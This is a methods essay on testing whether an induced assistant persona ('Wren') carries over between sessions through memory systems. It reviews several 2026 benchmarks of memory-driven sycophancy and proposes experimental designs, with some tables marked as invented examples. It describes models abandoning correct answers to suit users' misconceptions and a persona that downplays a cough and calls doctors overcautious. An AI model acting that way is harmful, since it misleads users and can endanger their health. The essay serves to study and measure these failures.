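Jain and colleagues write the Gemini result as "+45%", meaning a rise of 45 percentage points, from 30% to about 75%. A relative rise of 45% would have taken Gemini only to about 44%. The figure comes from a regression in which the outcome is 0 or 1 for each answer and the coefficient is 0.450. That coefficient describes only students who were neither men nor liberal, the regression's reference group. Weighting the other terms by the make-up of the 38 gives an average rise of about 42 points.

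Points also have a drawback, because the baseline limits how far a rate can move. GPT 4.1 Mini was already sycophantic in 73% of answers, so it could gain at most 27 points. It gained 16, about 61% of the available room, while Gemini gained 45, about 64% of its room. By that measure the profile affected the two models about equally. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), which studies whether a memory that helps an agent with one task harms it on another, ran into a similar limit. A memory can only spoil an answer that would have been right without it, and the relevant memories had only 16 such cases, too few to detect any rate of harm below 44%. If a model plays down coughs in 80% of ordinary sessions, Wren can add at most 20 points. The probes should therefore be questions on which the ordinary assistant seldom resembles her, and the report should always give the baseline rate next to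 the difference.

### What synthetic chats do to a memory-off baseline

Four of the five models shifted significantly when their context held synthetic conversations unrelated to the student. Three became more agreeable and GPT 5.1 became less agreeable. If a test compares only memory on with memory off, part of the difference may therefore come from having more text in the context, whatever the text is about.

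The students' own conversations raised Gemini's sycophancy by 11.7 points, and a researcher with only the no-context baseline would attribute all of that to what the model had learned about the student. The synthetic chats raised it by 9.2 points, so about 2.5 points are attributable to the student's own material. For GPT 4.1 Mini, none of the increase is, since the synthetic chats had a slightly larger effect than the real ones.

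GPT 5.1 showed the opposite pattern. Compared with no context, its 4.9-point change with real conversations was not significant, and Jain and colleagues conclude that user context did not change its behaviour. Compared with synthetic text of the same length, the change was about 14 points, or 11 in a second regression that analyses all the context types together. Length seems to have made this model more critical while the student's material made it more agreeable, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Comparing only against memory off can therefore hide carryover as well as exaggerate it.

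The Llama figures deserve less weight. With some contexts the model's answers degenerated into nonsense, so the researchers excluded 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones. The 15.2 and 24.7 points therefore come from different subsets of students, and the difference between them means little.

These contexts were also very long. A typical memory system injects a few notes, and irrelevant text of that size may shift a model much less than 34,000 tokens did. The neutral session in the four-cell design controls for length if its notes are about as long as Wren's. They might not be, since an extractor may write more about a strange session than a neutral one. The researcher can compare the token counts of the two stores and pad the shorter one with filler.

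Length can't explain the effect of the memory profiles, which were the shortest context and had the largest effect on three models. The effect could come from the information about the student or from the instruction to use it in the surrounding prompt. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction matters more than the user's context does. Consistent with this, neither the student's gender nor their politics made a significant difference, and neither did how accurately the model had inferred the student's personality, in the two models where they could test it. The study didn't test another student's profile in the same prompt, which would have done much to separate these explanations. If a stranger's profile had raised Gemini's rate by 40 points, hardly any of the effect would have depended on whose profile it was.

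The profile results are also a reason not to treat the full transcript as a ceiling on how often the assistant acts as Wren. For Claude, GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, 20 sentences changed the answers far more than the whole conversation did. A note reading "The user wants the assistant to be Wren", placed under an instruction to personalise, might bring Wren back more reliably than the full induction session, in which case the gap between the two would not measure what the memory system lost. The transcript is still worth running, because if the assistant stays in its ordinary character with all of Wren's words in context, a faulty extractor is unlikely to be the reason.

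The second outcome, perspective sycophancy, is the extent to which an answer adopts the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on ten US political topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation in context. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their politics on a four-point scale. On average, context made no significant difference (+0.18 points for Claude, −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini), but it did when the model had accurately inferred the student's politics. Students rated that accuracy on a five-point scale, and each additional point was associated with an increase in perspective sycophancy of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. An average near zero can therefore hide an effect among users whose views the model inferred correctly. A Wren experiment could also show an average near zero if the extractor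 kept her in only a fifth of the stores, which is a reason to read the stores before concluding that nothing carried over.

Jain and colleagues compared models given some context with models given none, but *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the journalism magazine CJR, describes the research as testing models "with and without memory enabled". The researchers say they could not study the memory features of commercial products because the companies do not offer them through their developer interfaces, so they built their profiles with a method from earlier research. The 45 points therefore do not measure the effect of switching on Gemini's own memory.

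### Other people's memories and irrelevant text

Swapping in another user's memory tests whether the assistant responds to this particular history or to having any history at all. For Wren, the swapped notes might come from a stranger who had only ordinary conversations. These notes should not conflict with the probe. If they mention asthma, for example, a question about a cough becomes a different question. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* similarly kept the stored facts mundane (one user works in payroll at a hospital) so that they would not clash with any scenario.

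Swapping one stored memory for another can give misleading results, as a robotics study shows. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested robot policies that use memory. In a task about remembering a colour, it replaced the stored record with one from another episode, which held either the same fact or a different one. A control changed the stored numbers by the smallest amount a computer can represent. Over 388 pairs, the different-fact swaps altered 14.2% of outcomes, the same-fact swaps 13.1%, and the control 11.9%. Because these rates were so close, the swaps could not establish that the robots were using the particular fact.

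The same precaution makes sense for a language model that samples its answers. Before interpreting the changes after a swap, the researcher should repeat the probe with the user's own notes, perhaps with one date reformatted, and count how many sessions still change. Jain and colleagues' political test lacks this control. Students gave different ratings to the two explanations in 48% of the pairs, where one explanation was written with context and the other without. No pair had two explanations written without context, so some of that 48% must be the ordinary difference between any two answers to the same question.

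Irrelevant text is rarely neutral, so matched filler is a less simple baseline than it looks. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, memories from random other tasks spoiled 14.5% of the answers that were right without memory, close to the 12.5% for relevant memories, although some of each may be random variation. Position also affected the results. When the researchers repeated a test with the same memory in a different place, agreement with the original result fell to a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Filler should therefore go exactly where the memory system would put its notes.

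The wording of filler can change a conclusion too. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* gave each simulated user a short character description and added two neutral 31-word descriptions as controls for length. One listed plain facts, such as being right-handed and wearing a watch. The other described the user as typical, with moods and opinions much like most people's. Neither changed the main outcome by more than 0.6 points on average, but the choice of control affected which characteristics had a significant effect. Nine did against the plain baseline. Of these, neuroticism and low knowledge of AI remained significant only against the list of facts, and a tendency to divide people into insiders and outsiders was significant against neither description. Telling a model that someone is typical is still an instruction about personality. Filler for a Wren test should therefore avoid describing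 the assistant, because "The assistant is polite and ordinary" would work against her persona. *ContextEcho* also includes a filler condition.

### Memory and manner in the same experiment

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* crosses memory with the assistant's manner, which makes it the closest existing design to the four cells. The assistant was neutral, prosocial (told to promote the user's independence) or sycophantic (told to put the user's comfort and approval first), and in each style it had either five facts about the user or none. Each conversation was a single session, although the facts were presented as coming from earlier ones, so the study measured the effect of supplied facts and instructions, not carryover.

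It measures mind attribution, which is language that represents a speaker as thinking, feeling or wanting. For each message, a classifier trained on a judge model's labels recorded who attributed a mind to whom. The assistant's attributions to itself are closest to Wren, who claims feelings, but that category is much broader and includes statements like "I think that's smart". Thirteen pairings of a user model with an assistant model produced the 21,840 conversations in the analysis. The table gives the average changes in the share of messages, in percentage points. Asterisks again mark changes that were not significant.

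| Change in the assistant | User attributes a mind to the assistant | Assistant attributes a mind to itself | Assistant attributes a mind to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory instead of none | +3.2 | +1.8* | −1.0* |
| Sycophantic instead of neutral | +1.0* | +15.2 | +11.1 |
| Prosocial instead of neutral | 0.0* | −8.6 | +6.1 |

Facts about the user did little to make the assistant speak as though it had a mind, but one paragraph of instructions about manner had a large effect. This suggests that results in the neutral, memory-on cell of a Wren test may be close to those in the memory-off cells, at least for claims about feelings. However, the memory prompt probably helped keep the effect of the facts small, because it included a rule against claims about the assistant's relationship with the user. Notes from an affectionate evening could have a larger effect without such a rule.

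The averages hide large differences between models. The sycophantic instructions raised the assistant's attributions to itself by 35 points when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the assistant, and by 5 to 7 points with the other three models. The effect of memory on users varied with the model playing the user: 9.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3.8 for GPT-6-luna, 1.0 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and zero for OSim-8B, a model trained to simulate people. Much of this effect came from users asking how the assistant knew something, and without those messages the average fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points. A researcher therefore can't measure the neutral cell on one model and reuse the figure for another.

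The main analysis estimates each factor's average effect separately. The Wren estimate is an interaction, the effect of memory after an induction minus its effect after a neutral session. A regression estimates it only if the researcher includes a term for that interaction.

The study also shows how a baseline can change a detector's results. To check that assistants were using the facts, the researchers measured how often an assistant used two or more distinctive words from them before the user did. With memory, this happened in 80.6% of conversations for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 74.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Without memory, it still happened in 27.5% and 17.6%, where the matches must have come from guesswork and shared vocabulary because the assistants had never received the facts. Subtracting these memory-off rates puts Haiku ahead by 57 points to 53, although Flash has the higher raw figure.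 A search for Wren's favourite phrases would also produce false alarms, at a rate that would differ from model to model.

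## Finding which memory step is responsible

A difference of 25 points between the Wren condition and the neutral one shows that something carried over from one session to the next, but not how. The extractor may have written a vivid note about Wren, or it may have written a bland note that the model then received with an instruction to personalise. A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because the extractor may have left Wren out of its notes, or the model may have received a full account of her and not used it.

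Researchers have used two designs to narrow down which memory step is responsible. In one, they give the model finished notes, so the test covers injection and enactment but not extraction. In the other, they feed a conversation to a functioning memory system and then question a model that receives the system's output. Each of the four benchmarks below uses one of these designs. They measured how models use stored information about a user, focusing mainly on sycophancy, and none induced a persona.

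### Starting from finished notes

Pulipaka and colleagues' PersistBench gives models notes that are already written. Each of its 500 items pairs a question with 4 to 16 short notes about an invented user, placed in a system prompt modelled on those of commercial assistants. In 200 items, the notes include details from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the model fails if those details affect its answer. In another 200, the notes record the user's beliefs or self-image, and the model fails if it slants a neutral answer to suit them. The other 100 items are a control, with questions the model can answer well only by using the notes.

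The control catches models that pass by ignoring their memory. GPT-4o let irrelevant notes into its answers on only 13% of the leakage items, but it also missed or only partly used the helpful notes on 53% of the control items. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the leakage items and 2% of the control items. A Wren test needs a similar control. If the assistant shows no sign of Wren, the researcher should check that it still uses a harmless note from the same store, such as the name of the user's dog.

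PersistBench's items came from a search for failures, so its median failure rates (53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy) don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use. A generator model wrote notes and a question on a given theme, three target models answered, and a judge model scored how badly the answers failed. Monte Carlo tree search then produced variations on the most promising pairs. The best pairs went through a second round with three models, which were meant to be new, though MiniMax-M2 took part in both rounds for the sycophancy items. People discarded items that seemed unnatural. Of 875 leakage candidates, 204 remained.

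Write $F$ for a failure and $S$ for the event that a real session resembles the selected items. Then

$$P(F) = P(F \mid S)\,P(S) + P(F \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S).$$

The benchmark estimates only $P(F \mid S)$. If 2% of real sessions resembled the leakage items and leakage never happened elsewhere, a 53% failure rate on those items would mean leakage in about 1% of all sessions. If half of sessions resembled them, it would be about 27%. Nobody has measured $P(S)$, the share of sessions that resemble the items. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that their sycophancy items "approximate deployment risk", but the way the items were selected makes that hard to accept. On the leakage items, five models failed 15 percentage points more often after the second round of selection than before it. Failure rates on the sycophancy items hardly changed, because the first search had already pushed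 them to between 80% and 100%.

The counting rule raises the rates further, because each model answered every leakage and sycophancy item three times and a single bad answer made the item a failure. With one try per item, the median rates across models are 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy. Counting the worst of three tries makes sense for a rare and serious harm, but a researcher who wants the chance that Wren appears in a given session should report the single-try rate.

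The main results don't include a condition without memory. Pulipaka and colleagues ran one as an additional control, but only for sycophancy. Five models answered all 200 questions without notes and failed about 30% of the time on average. The judge model still saw the notes, so it may have marked down answers for agreeing with a belief that the answering model had never received. For leakage, they swapped the notes for those of other items. Failure rates were between 2% and 20% on 50 items with swapped notes, down from between 4% and 59.5% with the original notes. The original range must come from the full set of 200, because 59.5% of 50 is not a whole number, so the two ranges describe different sets of items. The same swap cut sycophancy by 53 points or more in every model tested. That is far too much for a difference in items to explain, so the sycophancy failures depended heavily on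 the content of the notes.

Pulipaka and colleagues also varied the injection step while leaving the notes unchanged. In one test, they injected only notes whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% reduced average leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on the control items rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter was evidently withholding nearly everything. In another test, a separate model chose which notes to inject. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and sycophancy hardly changed. This is what one would expect if leakage and sycophancy enter at different points. A filter can recognise an unrelated note, but a user's opinion on the question's topic looks relevant. If Wren asks about a cough, her view of doctors would pass the filter, while a note of her name might not.

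### From a conversation to an answer

*Recalling Too Well*, a paper from the AI vendor Writer, gives the clearest example of the second design in its benchmark MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests). MIST starts from 598 multiple-choice questions, about two thirds on science and medicine and the rest on everyday moral choices. For each question, a model invents a misconception that would lead a user to one particular wrong option. Two models then act out a conversation of up to four turns each, with one playing a user who defends the misconception and the other an assistant who politely corrects it.

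The tested model answers the question in five conditions. In the zero-shot condition, it sees only the question. In the chat-history condition, it sees the whole conversation followed by the question, as if the user had continued it. In the other three, a memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) processes the conversation, and the model sees a bulleted list of the notes the system returns, followed by the question.

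The main measure, strict sycophancy, is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the option favoured by the user's misconception:

$$\text{strict sycophancy} = \frac{|B|}{|C|}.$$

Here $C$ is the set of questions the model answers correctly on a first pass with no context, and $B$ is the subset of $C$ on which it picks the favoured wrong option in the condition under test. For example, suppose a model gets 190 of 200 moral questions right on the first pass. With notes in the context, it switches to the favoured wrong option on 76 of those 190, so its sycophancy rate is 76 / 190 = 40%. The ten questions it first got wrong are excluded, whatever it answers later.

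The following table gives the results for GPT-5.2, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral | Accuracy, moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.3% | 1.0% | 94.8% |
| Chat history | 1.1% | 5.7% | 89.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.6% |

The zero-shot condition contains nothing to be sycophantic about, but its rate is above zero because the model answers twice. The first pass determines $C$, and a second query with the same prompt determines $B$. A model's answers can differ between identical queries even at the most deterministic setting, which the researchers used. About 1% of the correct answers moved to the favoured option for reasons unrelated to the user, and this rate is the measure's noise floor.

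The full conversation raised GPT-5.2's moral sycophancy by less than 5 points over that floor, while a few notes drawn from the same conversation raised it by 17 to 40. Other models behaved similarly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.6% with the conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. The amount of text can't explain the larger increases, because Mem0's notes had the largest effect even though they were the shortest of the three systems', averaging 47 tokens per moral question.

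Some of the effect on moral questions may be defensible. One question describes Sam, who faces a bully demanding lunch money, and asks what "the user" should do. If the model has a note that the user prefers to walk away from confrontation, it may recommend walking away to tailor its advice, not because it has given up a correct answer. This could partly explain why the rates are so much lower on science questions, where the user's preferences should not affect the answer.

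### Swapping the text and its wrapping

The chat-history and memory conditions differ in both the text the model reads and its format, which is conversation turns for chat history and a list headed "Available memories" for memory. Either difference could produce the gap, so the researchers varied the text and format independently and added a third, minimal prompt. The table gives the sycophancy rates on the moral questions. The top-left figure comes from the main experiment.

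| Text | As conversation turns | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 20.0% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

The 31.2% is GPT-5.2's average rate across the three memory systems, so the other figures for notes are probably averages too. In every column, the notes produce more sycophancy than the conversation they came from. But the rate also rises from left to right in both rows, even though the text stays the same.

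The gap to explain runs from the top left to the bottom right, 25.5 points. A researcher could get from one to the other by changing the text first or the wrapping first, and averaging over the two routes gives

$$\text{text: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(20.0 - 5.7) + (31.2 - 21.4)\big] \approx 12, \qquad \text{wrapping: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(21.4 - 5.7) + (31.2 - 20.0)\big] \approx 13.5.$$

By this calculation, extraction accounts for slightly less than half of the gap, and the way the system presents its notes accounts for the rest. The researchers nevertheless call extraction the "primary culprit". They report that the notes raised moral sycophancy by a factor of 1.55 and the memory prompt by a factor of 1.31, but those ratios leave out the ordinary conversation, where the rate was 5.7%. On science questions, the text of the notes matters more than their presentation (about 1.8 points against 1.0),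 although differences that small are close to the noise. The results suggest that both steps contribute, and that a perfect extractor would still have left GPT-5.2 with a moral sycophancy rate of about 21%.

The wrapping probably matters, even when the words are the same, because in an ordinary conversation the correction appears in the assistant's own turn, and the model tends to stay consistent with it. Under "Available memories", the same exchange reads as background about the user. If that is right, the effect could be reversed for Wren, because the assistant's own position was the sensible one in these conversations but was the persona's in Wren's session. Returning the old turns as turns might therefore bring out more of Wren than a list of notes would, as Fraile Navarro's experiments with Paul also suggest.

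The researchers also tested whether the notes mislead because they are short. They replaced the notes with model-written summaries ranging from severely compressed to nearly complete. Sycophancy showed no consistent trend with summary length. It was lower than with extracted notes at every length, and on the moral questions it averaged 57% of the rate with extracted notes. Which information the text keeps therefore seems to matter more than its length.

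### Whose words survive extraction

An extractor that keeps only what the user said would lose most of Wren, because the assistant made Wren's claims. The closest published evidence comes from a variation in which the researchers changed how the assistant and the user behaved in the earlier conversation. The assistant either agreed with the user's mistaken view or criticised it, and after criticism the user either persisted or gave way. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 was sycophantic on the moral questions afterwards.

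| Earlier conversation | Chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant criticised, user persisted | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant criticised, user gave way | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

With Mem0, the later rate was almost the same whether the assistant had agreed or objected. With Zep, an objection lowered the rate by 9.1 points, close to the 10.2-point drop when the model could read the whole conversation. The researchers place MemOS between the two, which is true of the proportional drop, but its 12.7-point drop on the moral questions was the largest of all. Once the user gave way, the rate collapsed with all three systems. Mem0's notes followed the user's words closely but barely followed the assistant's.

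The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant's words, because a user who meets resistance also talks differently. A simulated user who says "I see your point about reporting, but..." puts part of the assistant's argument into a user turn, where any extractor may pick it up. In one case, the assistant's position entered the store by way of the user, through a MemOS note recording that the user acknowledged the assistant's explanation of a class of algorithms.

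The examples of extracted notes show three things that could happen to Wren's opinion that doctors are overcautious. An extractor like Mem0's might drop it unless the user repeated it. Zep stored some advice with its source ("Assistant advises accounting for potential differences in smoking habits"), and a similar note would attribute the opinion to Wren. Zep also stored statements without a speaker, such as one that redness can be an early sign of pressure damage. If Wren's opinion were stored that way, an assistant would retrieve the claim without Wren's name and might repeat it in its ordinary voice, with no persona involved.

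The researchers tried to reduce the sycophancy by changing a different step each time, which helps locate the fault. They worked with Mem0, which had a sycophancy rate of 41.0% on the moral questions in these runs. Adding a warning that the notes might reflect opinions or misconceptions lowered the rate to 26.5%. The warning came after extraction, so a good part of the problem lay in how the model treated the notes. Relabelling the assistant's turns as the user's before Mem0 processed them lowered the rate to 20.3%, which shows that Mem0 had been discarding the corrections because of who spoke them. Replacing extraction with a prose summary that recorded who had said what lowered it to 12.8%, still about twice the rate with the full conversation.

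The relabelling also caused errors that the score doesn't measure. Mem0 merged the two speakers into one, typically noting that the user "holds conflicting views" on a question where the user had held one view and the assistant the other. Relabelling Wren's session would cause her opinions to be recorded as the user's.

These results are for the vendors' hosted services as they ran in March 2026. The researchers could not see inside the services, so they inferred the mechanism from the swaps. Sometimes a service returned nothing, and the model saw only the question. This happened most often with Zep, for about 6% of the moral questions. A researcher who doesn't log the returned text would count those cases as resistance to sycophancy.

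### Right notes and wrong answers

In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran simulated dialogues of about ten turns through seven memory systems and, for each wrong answer, checked whether the retrieved notes had contained what the model needed. With Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, 61% to 62% of the errors made by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, came after the relevant notes had reached it. These results seem at first to contradict the case against extraction, because they suggest that the larger problem is how the model uses the notes it receives.

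Part of the disagreement comes from how the study sorts errors. If an extractor records a passing remark as a definite belief and the model follows that note, the study counts this as a use error because the note was present, although better extraction might have prevented it. The study also checks only the text that retrieval returned, so it counts evidence as a retrieval failure whether the extractor never stored it or the search failed to find it. Telling these two cases apart requires checking the memory store.

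The dialogues differ too. In MIST, the assistant corrects the user, and extraction can lose the correction. Xiang and colleagues plant the user's belief or preference more lightly, and their dialogue plans give the assistant other work, such as clarifying requirements. These dialogues contain little correction to lose, so the full transcript should do about as much harm as the extracted notes. On factual questions where a remembered association points to a wrong answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user's memory in 18.7% of cases with no memory, 32.7% with the full transcript and 32.5% with Mem0. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 27.4%, 44.7% and 46.0%. Mem0, which looks so harmful in MIST, did about as much harm as the transcript here, though some of the other memory systems did more.

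One of the five tasks shows the steps separately. Its dialogue contains both solid evidence and a user preference that conflicts with it. For instance, one laptop has better specifications, but the user prefers another. The model should follow the evidence. The table breaks down Qwen3-8B's results by what the memory system returned. The shares don't add up to 100%. Mem0 returned only the evidence in a further 3.3% of cases, where accuracy was 70%, and presumably returned neither in the rest.

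| System | Only the preference returned | Accuracy then | Both returned | Accuracy then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 89.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 51.5% | 6.5% | 40.5% | 36.4% |
| A-Mem | 0% | – | 100% | 25.9% |

LightMem's failures come almost entirely from missing evidence, and A-Mem's entirely from what the model did with complete information. Mem0 has both problems. If its store had always returned the evidence along with the preference, and the model had done as well as it did when both arrived, overall accuracy would have risen from about 21% to only about 36%. Similarly, two memory systems could give the same low Wren score, one because it never stored her and the other because the model read about her but stayed in its ordinary character.

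A second outcome measure helps to distinguish these cases. Another task asks whether the model can tell that a preference doesn't apply, as when a user who likes the cheapest travel for solo trips is now travelling with tired parents. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on that task fell from 70% with the full dialogue to 13% with Mem0, but the share of answers that wrongly followed the preference rose only from 24.7% to 27.0%. Most of the new errors were therefore of other kinds, most likely because the notes lacked details of the current trip. A Wren test that recorded only whether the assistant was "different from usual" would not separate these two kinds of change.

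The model may also follow an old note after a newer one contradicts it. When a user had changed their mind, A-Mem returned both versions in 98.6% of cases, and Qwen3-8B chose correctly in only 24% of those. With Mem0, it was right in 53% of cases when it received only the newer note and in 26% when it received both. Retractions worked much better in MIST, but that test used GPT-5.2, and the user retracted the view within the same short conversation. If a user tells the assistant a week later to stop being Wren, the store may keep both the old and new notes, and the assistant may still follow the old one.

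### Where retrieval goes wrong

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) studied a wider problem they call over-personalisation, which includes sycophancy, bringing up the user's details where they don't belong, and giving similar personalised answers to different questions. Their 1,700 questions draw on LoCoMo, a collection of long, multi-session conversations between pairs of speakers, with one speaker recast as the user and the other as the assistant. Every memory system they tested lowered a model's score, by 26.2% to 61.1% of what the same model scored without memory.

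Simple search over past passages lowered the average score the least. With GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 83.1 (higher is better) to 56.0 with simple search, 46.3 with Mem0 and around 41 with MemU and MemOS, which summarise more heavily. As in MIST, the systems that rewrite conversations did worse than the one that returned them unchanged. This evidence is weaker, though, because the systems also differ in how much they return and how they search for it.

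Hu and colleagues then looked at the retrieved text. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, the memory systems still returned many notes, most of them with low similarity to the question, when they could have returned none. The models also gave the notes more than twice as much attention per token as the question. Attention weights show where a model is reading rather than what changed its answer, so this is only suggestive. The questions designed to look related to the user's interests are more informative, because the notes there scored high on similarity (about 80% for MemU) and still misled the models. As with the model-chosen notes in PersistBench, a better filter would not have removed them. Five methods of filtering or condensing the notes before the model answered recovered at most 20%, and the ones that helped most also tended to weaken the model's recall of facts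 about the user.

A memory system can fail to supply facts from earlier sessions and still change how the model answers. In this study, GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 answered only 6% of LoCoMo's own questions about the conversations correctly, against 78% with MemOS, yet Mem0 still lowered the model's over-personalisation score by 44%. Something in the set-up may have failed, since Mem0 scored 74% on a multiple-choice version with GPT-5.2 in *Recalling Too Well*. Even so, an assistant that can't remember Wren may still be influenced by her.

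LoCoMo also allows a test outside the benchmark's three categories. The speaker recast as the assistant has friends, hobbies and opinions, so the memory systems processed many sessions that attributed these to the assistant. A researcher could check whether the models later spoke as though they had them. Nobody would have talked the assistant into this persona, but it would otherwise reach a later session by the same route as Wren.

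The four designs compare as follows.

| Study | Source of the notes | Condition without memory | Full-conversation condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Ready-made | Sycophancy items only, five models | No |
| *Recalling Too Well* | Three memory systems | Yes | Yes |
| Xiang and colleagues | Seven memory systems | Yes, on factual questions | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Four memory systems | Yes | No |

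### Separating the steps for Wren

A researcher with access to the memory store can combine the two designs by running the induction session once, letting the memory system process it, and then sending the same probe to several forks that differ only in the injected text. The results below are invented and reuse the 40% and 15% from the four-cell example.

| Text injected in the probe session | Assistant acts as Wren |
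|---|---|
| Notes from the neutral session | 15% |
| Notes that the system retrieved after Wren's session | 40% |
| Everything the system stored from Wren's session | 45% |
| An accurate note written by the researcher | 65% |

The researcher's note shows what the model does when extraction and search both work well, and it raises the rate by 50 points over the neutral session. The real system raised it by 25. Search accounts for 5 of the missing 25 points, because injecting the whole store raised the rate only from 40% to 45%, and extraction accounts for the other 20. If the rate with the researcher's note had been 17%, the problem would instead be that the model did not adopt the persona even when given a full description of it.

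Like the full transcript, the researcher's note isn't an upper limit. If the extractor wrote something stronger, the loss at extraction would be negative. The swaps in MIST also show that a text's effect depends on its wrapping, so each text should be tested under at least two wrappings, the product's own instructions and a plain heading. Four texts and two wrappings make eight cells. Roughly 100 independent induction sessions would give each cell a margin of error of about 10 points, although comparisons between cells would be more precise because the forks share the same inductions.

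The researcher can also write the note in several versions that differ in who holds the opinion about doctors. "In an earlier session the assistant, calling itself Wren, said that doctors are overcautious" attributes the opinion to the persona. "The user thinks doctors are overcautious" attributes it to the user, as an extractor trained on the user's words would tend to do, and "Doctors are overcautious" attributes it to no one. All three might lead the assistant to play down a cough, so the researcher also needs the off-topic probes to tell their effects apart.

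## Telling recall from carried behaviour

If the memory system injects an accurate stored note about Wren, the assistant may be able to report that it once spoke as Wren, which is recall. It may also speak and act as Wren again, which is enactment. Either can happen without the other, so a test has to measure both. The question about the cough tests enactment, and "What have we talked about before?", asked in a separate session, tests recall. The table below sorts the possible outcomes of one induction session.

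| | Acts as Wren | Acts as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Can report Wren | It plays down the cough and signs off as Wren. In the other session, it describes the evening when it took the name. | It recommends a doctor in its ordinary voice. In the other session, it describes the evening. |
| Cannot report Wren | It plays down the cough in Wren's warm manner. In the other session, it mentions nothing about her. | It recommends a doctor in its ordinary voice. In the other session, it mentions nothing about her. |

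An assistant that both reports Wren and behaves like her shows persona carryover, provided that assistants with no Wren session in their history rarely do the same. If it can only report her, the memory system worked but the persona did not carry over. A study that tested only recall would count this as carryover, even though the assistant gave the user with the cough ordinary advice.

Results are easiest to misread when the assistant acts like Wren but can't report her. The model may be relaxed about coughs by default, and then the neutral group will behave the same way. The extractor may have kept Wren's view of doctors and dropped her name. Or the search may have returned a note about her for the cough question but nothing for the vaguer question about past conversations. Reading the injected text in both sessions distinguishes the last two explanations. If the assistant neither acts like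 Wren nor reports her, the induction may have failed, or one of the memory steps may have lost her.

Here are invented counts for 100 induction sessions, which keep the 40% enactment rate of the earlier examples.

| | Acts as Wren | Acts as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Can report Wren | 30 | 40 |
| Cannot report Wren | 10 | 20 |

In the neutral group, 15 of 100 assistants act like Wren and none can report her. In the induced group, 40 of 100 act like her and 70 can report her, so a recall test alone would put carryover at 70%, while the enactment test puts it at 25 points above the neutral group. Of the 70 that can report her, 43% act like her, compared with 33% of the other 30. The gap between those two rates isn't a reliable measure of how much recall affects enactment, because the researcher didn't choose which runs would recall her. A vivid induction could lead the extractor to write a fuller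 note and to keep the parts that change behaviour. Injecting different notes into forks of the same store avoids this problem, since the researcher then controls what the assistant can recall.

### Knowing something and acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) filled in this kind of table in *Know It, Act on It*, but for users' preferences rather than an assistant's persona. They fed 16 systems the conversations of 50 invented users piece by piece and tested 1,000 preferences in two ways. In the recall test, the user asks a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the behaviour test, the same user asks for a picnic spot and a packing list for spring without mentioning pollen. A judge model compares the answer with one the tested model gives without memory, and passes the answer if it takes better account of the allergy. The two tests run in separate sessions so that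 neither can prime the other.

The researchers summarise the result as a utilisation rate,

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{recalled and acted}}}{N_{\text{recalled and acted}} + N_{\text{recalled only}}}.$$

Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it read the whole history and 54.6% when it read Mem0's notes instead. Health and therapy preferences had the lowest rates of any type, even where recall was similar.

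The utilisation rate leaves out cases in which a system passed the behaviour test but failed the recall test. The results for Zep suggest that many of these cases are accidents. Zep recalled 52.9% of preferences that users stated outright, but only 2.3% of those they mentioned in passing. Its pass rate on the behaviour test hardly changed, at 11.2% on average over all conditions and 10.8% for preferences mentioned in passing. About one answer in ten therefore passed even when Zep recalled almost nothing, presumably because two answers to an open question always differ somewhat and the judge model sometimes preferred one for unrelated reasons. A researcher who found that 10% of assistants acted like Wren but could not report her would need the neutral group's rate before drawing any conclusion.

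A model can recall a memory without acting on it, even when retrieval is not at fault. In *We Are What We Remember*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of long chats between users and assigned fictional characters, with 511 recall questions and 310 situations that call for a memory without mentioning it. A response to a situation had to reflect the memory, for example by keeping a distance that the user once asked for, rather than offer generic sympathy. With the relevant memories placed directly in its context, the model answered 96.67% of the recall questions correctly but used the memory in only 50.65% of the situations. The rate was 61.54% for situations about the character's own principles, the category closest to a persona, and 20.00% for those about the user's preferences.

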